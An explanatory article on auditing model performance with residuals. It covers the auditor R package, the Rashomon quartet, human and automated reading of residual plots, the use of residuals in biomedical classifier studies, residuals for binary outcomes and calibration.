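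On the radar plot, the forest had the best MSE and RROC scores, support vector regression had the best MAE and REC scores, and linear regression was worst on all four. Because the REC score repeats the MAE and the RROC score nearly repeats the MSE, the even split between the first two models reflects only one disagreement, between the MSE and the MAE.

The outliers may well explain it. Two errors of 80 among 2,000 rows add only 0.08 to the MAE but about 6.5 to the MSE, while random noise in the other rows adds at most 0.5 to the MSE. Gosiewska and Biecek audited all three models on the data used to train them, so the forest had probably also memorised part of the two extreme values, which would lower its MSE without improving its predictions for new cases.

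Gosiewska and Biecek used a residual plot to identify the two rows, removed them and refitted the models. Support vector regression was now clearly the best on the radar plot, and its predictions were also the closest to the observed values. In the boxplots, the forest had smaller residuals than the linear model.

They write that the two rows had a high influence on the structure of all the models, but a residual plot cannot show influence. The rows had little effect on the linear regression's predictions. Each outlier has a leverage of about 0.003, so removing it would change the prediction for that row by only about 0.25. The linear model's scores improved mainly because two very large errors no longer counted towards the averages. With real data, the analyst would need a reason to delete such rows, because an unusual outcome may be correct.

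The last step was to look for patterns in the remaining errors. Splitting the residual density plot by X4 showed that the linear model's residuals had a different distribution for each value of X4, unlike those of the other two models. The three groups in the plot against X1 then pointed to the interaction that the linear model lacks. This diagnosis is sound even on training data, because a linear regression with so few coefficients cannot memorise 1,998 rows.

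The ranking is less reliable because the order could change on new data. Gosiewska and Biecek could easily have checked this by simulating another 2,000 rows from the formula.

### The Rashomon quartet

In the examples so far, the residuals revealed differences that the RMSE did not show. *Performance is not enough* (Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues, 2023) presents a case in which the residuals are much less helpful, called the Rashomon quartet. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same event in very different ways. The statistician Leo Breiman had used "Rashomon" in 2001 for models that perform equally well but describe the data differently.

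The quartet consists of four models fitted to the same 1,000 simulated observations. The outcome is

y = sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) + ε,

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1/3. A third input, x₃, has no effect on the outcome, but each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.9. On a separate test set, all four models have an R² of 0.729 and an RMSE of 0.354. Even at the fourth decimal place, their RMSEs range only from 0.3535 to 0.3537. The models nevertheless use the inputs differently:

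- The linear regression gives x₁ a coefficient more than three times as large as that of x₂. The coefficient of x₃ is small, negative and not statistically significant.
- The decision tree uses only x₁, and its predictions level off at both extremes.
- The random forest uses all three inputs, with x₁ about twice as important as each of the others.
- The neural network gives x₁ and x₂ about equal importance, and its predictions do not move steadily in one direction as x₃ increases.

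Biecek and colleagues had to search for this result. They tried a few dozen settings of the formula to bring the errors close together, then about a thousand random seeds for the training data to make the errors agree to the third decimal place. The quartet therefore shows that such a case is possible, but not how common it is. The match is closer than it needs to be, though, because few teams would choose a model based on a difference in the third decimal place.

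Biecek and colleagues also compared the residuals and found that the four models tend to be too high or too low for the same observations. They suggest noise may be the reason, and the size of the errors supports this. Even predictions from the true formula would have an RMSE of about 0.333, so noise that all four models share makes up about 89% of each model's MSE. Their residuals would have a correlation of about 0.89 even if the models' own mistakes were unrelated. Residual plots can still help with individual models, and Biecek and colleagues point out that the plots would give a reason to replace the linear regression with a more flexible model. But the plots would not show that the forest uses x₃ and the tree does not.

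With less noise, residuals separate such models easily. Biecek and colleagues give a simpler example, the Rashomon couple, in which the outcome is an exact function of one input between −1 and 1:

f(x) = sign(x) · |x|^((√3 − 1)/2).

The best straight line through the origin is about 1.27x. The best step function predicts −0.73 for negative inputs and +0.73 for positive ones. Both have an MSE of about 0.04, but the line is never wrong by more than about 0.31, while the step function is wrong by almost 0.73 near zero. A plot of the residuals against x would make this difference obvious.

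Biecek and colleagues compared the models in the quartet using partial dependence profiles. The software sets one input to the same value for every observation, leaves the other inputs as they are and averages the predictions, then repeats this for other values. The profiles of the four models differ clearly, and their 95% confidence intervals hardly overlap.

The profiles have a weakness when inputs are strongly correlated, because they average over combinations that almost never occur, such as a high x₁ with a low x₃. Models can disagree about these cases without affecting their test scores. Biecek and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend other profiles for correlated inputs. The disagreement could still matter after release. If x₃ stopped following x₁, the forest's predictions would change with an input that has no effect on the outcome, while the tree's would not. Held-out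 data from the original source could not reveal this difference, because x₁ and x₃ nearly always move together there.

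## Judging how much an audit has shown

Most of auditor's output is plots, so an audit depends on how well someone reads them. Gosiewska and Biecek demonstrate their plots on examples but report no test of whether people read them correctly. In *Local-diagnostics Plots*, Biecek and Burzykowski write that their local plots "lack objective measures of the quality of the model-fit" and mainly suit exploratory analysis. The best evidence on how well people read such plots comes from experiments with linear regression.

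### Picking the real plot out of a lineup

People easily see patterns in random scatter. A lineup guards against this by hiding the real residual plot among 19 null plots, which show simulated residuals from a model with no faults. A viewer who has not seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different. If the model is right, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. If several viewers independently pick it, the model is probably wrong.

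Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, collected 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups from 443 people. Nearly all the real plots came from simulated linear regressions with a deliberate fault, either a missing curved term or heteroscedasticity. The faults varied in shape and strength, and each plot had 50, 100 or 300 points. Li and colleagues compared the viewers' verdicts with two formal tests. RESET tests for nonlinearity by checking whether powers of the predictions improve the fit, and Breusch-Pagan tests for heteroscedasticity by checking whether the squared residuals depend on the inputs.

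The main comparison used 279 lineups, each with 11 viewers. For nonlinearity, the formal test rejected the model in 69% of lineups, and the viewers rejected it in 32%. For heteroscedasticity, the figures were 76% and 56%. The viewers rejected only one model that the formal test had passed, and the test had nearly rejected that one too (p = 0.056).

Li and colleagues conclude that the formal tests are too sensitive, because many of the faults the tests detect are too small to matter. But the models were faulty, so the extra rejections were correct. The experiment did not measure whether the faults mattered, which depends on what a model is for, and Li and colleagues leave open how large a departure is too large. Their finding that viewers missed about two thirds of the curved relationships is more useful to an auditor, because it means that a plot with no visible pattern rules out only fairly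 strong faults.

Formal tests have a different weakness, because each is designed to detect a particular kind of fault. With its recommended setting, the RESET test did poorly on a curve with many turns. In a later paper, *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2024) fitted a regression to data points that form a dinosaur. The residuals also formed a dinosaur, but neither the RESET test nor the Breusch-Pagan test rejected the model, and both p-values were above 0.3.

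The same paper shows why a single plot can mislead. A correct regression with skewed inputs produced a triangular residual plot, because the spread was less visible at the end with few points. Reading the triangle as heteroscedasticity would have been a mistake, and the Breusch-Pagan test also gave a false positive (p = 0.046). In a lineup, the null plots had similar triangles, so the real one did not stand out.

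Someone using auditor normally sees one plot without any null plots beside it. The lineup experiment did not test people in that setting, so their error rate there is unknown, though they probably raise more false alarms than people viewing lineups do.

### Letting a neural network read the plots

Lineups take a lot of human effort, so Li and colleagues trained a neural network on 80,000 simulated residual plots. It estimates how far the residuals depart from those of a correct linear regression, using the measure

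D = log(1 + D_KL),

where D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. D is 0 for a correct model and usually lies below 7 for a faulty one. On new simulated plots, the network's estimates were off by about 0.43 on average. To test a model, the software also scores many null plots. The p-value is the proportion of them that score at least as high as the real plot.

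On plots from the lineup experiment, the network's decisions matched those of the formal tests in 86% of cases for heteroscedasticity and 80% for nonlinearity, but matched the human viewers' decisions in only 68% and 67%. The network was less sensitive than the formal tests and more sensitive than people, so it does not simply automate human judgement. Li and colleagues still advise analysts to read the plots themselves when they can.

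*Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presents an R package and a web page that make the network available to users. The package also refits the regression to 100 resampled data sets to check whether the result is stable. Users can adapt the package to other models. In one simulated example, an adapted version detected a missing squared term in a Poisson regression, a model for counts, but one example is not enough to estimate an error rate.

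People would probably miss weak patterns in a random forest's residuals too, since they would still be judging a plot of dots by eye. But the rejection rates and the network's scores come from linear regressions and may not apply to forests. Null plots are also harder to make for a forest, because it does not specify how its errors should be distributed. An analyst with held-out data could make them by randomly reassigning the residuals to the predictions, which would break any link between the two. Li and colleagues did not test this.

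### How biomedical researchers use the residuals

Several recent biomedical papers follow much the same procedure. The researchers train classifiers on gene-expression data, compare their residuals and AUCs, and treat the most important genes in the best-performing model as candidate biomarkers. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person.

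In *Identification of candidate biomarkers for NAFLD through bioinformatics analysis and machine learning*, Guo, Lou and colleagues (2026) used DALEX to compare eight classifiers for fatty liver disease. They had 192 training samples and 46 samples from a separate data set. A neural network had an AUC of 0.913 on the separate samples, and a generalised linear model had an AUC of 0.891. They chose the generalised linear model, citing its stable residuals and ease of interpretation.

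This may have been a sensible choice. The 46 samples came from 32 patients and 14 healthy people, which makes 448 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, so the difference in AUC amounts to about ten pairs. But the residuals only weakly support the choice, because Guo and colleagues report comparing them in the training cohort. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out part of the data, but do not report whether the residuals came from the parts left out.

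The same doubt arises in a 2026 study of 124 liver samples by Li, Yan and colleagues, *Characterization of lactylation-related genes for predictive model development and molecular subtyping*. They chose a random forest from four classifiers because it had the smallest residuals and the highest AUC. Their methods describe a 70/30 split, which would leave about 37 samples for testing, but they report the results for "the training cohort", their name for all 124 samples. If the residuals came from the data used to fit the models, memorisation gave the forest a large advantage.

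Even the 37 test samples would not have been fully held out, because the researchers had used all 124 samples to select the 21 input genes before splitting the data.

A kidney study by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), *An exploratory analysis of disulfidptosis-related gene signatures in minimal change disease*, has the same problem. It does not name DALEX but uses the same kinds of residual plot. The researchers selected genes using all 70 samples, then set aside about 21 for validation and chose a random forest with an AUC of 0.972. A simpler model built from the forest's four most important genes had an AUC of 0.839, but only 0.704 on 12 samples from elsewhere. Those 12 came from nine patients and three healthy people, so the model ranked 19 of the 27 patient-healthy pairs correctly.

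Some researchers do compare residuals on a test set. *Cuproptosis-related gene signatures define the immune microenvironment in diabetic nephropathy* (2025) reports that three of its four classifiers had relatively low test-set residuals, and it selects the one with the highest AUC.

### Residuals for yes-or-no outcomes

These comparisons have another difficulty, which would remain even with held-out data. As with the Titanic passengers, the outcome is 0 or 1 and the prediction is a probability, so even a perfect prediction usually leaves a large residual. If 70% of a group have a disease and the model gives everyone in it a probability of 0.7, the residuals are +0.3 for those who have it and −0.7 for the others.

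The size of a residual therefore reflects how uncertain the outcome is as well as how wrong the model is. An overconfident model can even appear better than a correct one. Suppose a second model gives everyone in the same group a probability of 1:

| Measure | Predicts 0.7 | Predicts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median absolute residual | 0.30 | 0 |
| MAE | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| RMSE | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The overconfident model scores better on the median and the MAE, while the correct one scores better on the RMSE. The square of the RMSE is the Brier score, a standard measure for predicted probabilities, and its expected value is lowest when the probabilities are right. The red RMSE dot in auditor's residual boxplots is therefore a better guide than the box for comparing classifiers.

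Plots of individual residuals are also hard to read. *logistic regression diagnostics*, a page in the documentation of the R package regressinator, shows a logistic regression that lacks a squared term. Its residuals form two bands, one for each outcome, as they would even if the model were right. One remedy is to sort the observations into bins and plot the average residual in each.

Randomised quantile residuals are another option. If p is the predicted probability of a 1, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 − p for an outcome of 0, and between 1 − p and 1 for an outcome of 1. If the model is right, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the inputs. In the regressinator example, they follow a curve when plotted against the variable whose squared term is missing from the model.

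A coding mistake can also make a classifier's residuals wrong. According to the DALEX documentation, the explainer uses the second column of predicted probabilities by default. R normally orders class names alphabetically, so if the classes are "disease" and "healthy", the second column gives the probability of being healthy. An analyst who codes disease as 1 would then subtract the wrong probability from every outcome.

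### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of cases given a probability of 0.7 turn out positive. A high AUC does not show that a model is calibrated, because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions and would stay the same if every probability were halved. Calibration alone is not enough either, because a model that gives everyone the average rate is calibrated but does not distinguish patients from healthy people.

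Gosiewska and colleagues list no calibration plot among auditor's functions. The package's MSE equals the Brier score when the outcome is 0 or 1, but that number combines calibration with how well the model separates the classes. An analyst can check calibration by averaging the residuals within narrow ranges of predicted probability. If the average is −0.1 for predictions near 0.7, only about 60% of those cases were positive.

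Guo and colleagues checked calibration separately, on their 46 external samples, and found good agreement. But about 70% of those samples came from patients, while roughly a quarter of the world's population has the disease. A model calibrated to such a sample would probably overstate the risk for the general population.

In a 2025 post on R-bloggers, Christian Lorentzen uses one linear model of about 3,000 Munich rents to show that the right diagnostics depend on the question. In his example, an investor wants to know whether central heating raises the rent. The model estimates an increase of 108 euros a month, with a 95% confidence interval from 87 to 129. This interval assumes constant error variance, so Lorentzen examines the residual plot, a check for which the training data are adequate. He finds signs of more spread at high rents.

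A prospective tenant who wants to know whether a particular rent is reasonable needs predictions that are right on average. Lorentzen checks this on held-out data, where the predictions are 2.1 euros too high on average, well within the standard error of 5.8. A reliability diagram, which compares predictions with average observed rents, suggests that the highest predictions are too low. Average errors by year of construction follow a curve, so the model's straight-line effect for that variable is too simple.

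Heteroscedasticity could make an investor's prediction interval unreliable without making a tenant's average prediction wrong. It would also matter to a tenant who wanted a range of plausible rents. An analyst therefore has to decide what the model is for before judging which warnings from the auditor package are serious.

### What residuals cannot reveal

Auditor needs numeric predictions and known outcomes. A written answer has no residual unless someone scores its quality numerically. Some outcomes also never become known. For example, a bank does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, so its residuals describe only the people it accepted.

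Recorded outcomes can be wrong as well. If a register lists every flat at 10% below its true price, a model trained on the register may have residuals that average zero even though its predictions are 10% too low. Occasional recording errors are easier to find, because they tend to cause large residuals.

Good residuals today do not guarantee good predictions elsewhere or later. Biecek and Burzykowski describe a model that works for one hospital's patients but not another's, and a model for spring-holiday loans that fails on loans for Christmas gifts. Residuals also cannot reveal when a model is right for the wrong reason, as with a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag.

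### The state of the software

The latest version of auditor, 1.3.5, came out on 30 October 2023 with only small technical repairs. The package last gained a new plot in May 2020. In November 2026 the package still passed its automated checks on current versions of R, and users had downloaded it about 2,100 times in the previous month. Passing these checks does not mean the scores are correct. The list of changes from ModelOriented (2023) includes no repair to the Peak score's sorting or to the scores that ignore new data.

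The R package autovi, which Li and colleagues actively maintain, adds null plots and a p-value to the ordinary residual plot. Another R package, DHARMa, compares the quantiles of rescaled residuals with their expected values and prints test results on its plots. It is especially useful for generalised linear models and for mixed models, which allow for groups of related observations. Both packages need a way to simulate what a correct model would produce. A random forest doesn't provide one, so auditor's plots are easier to use in that case.
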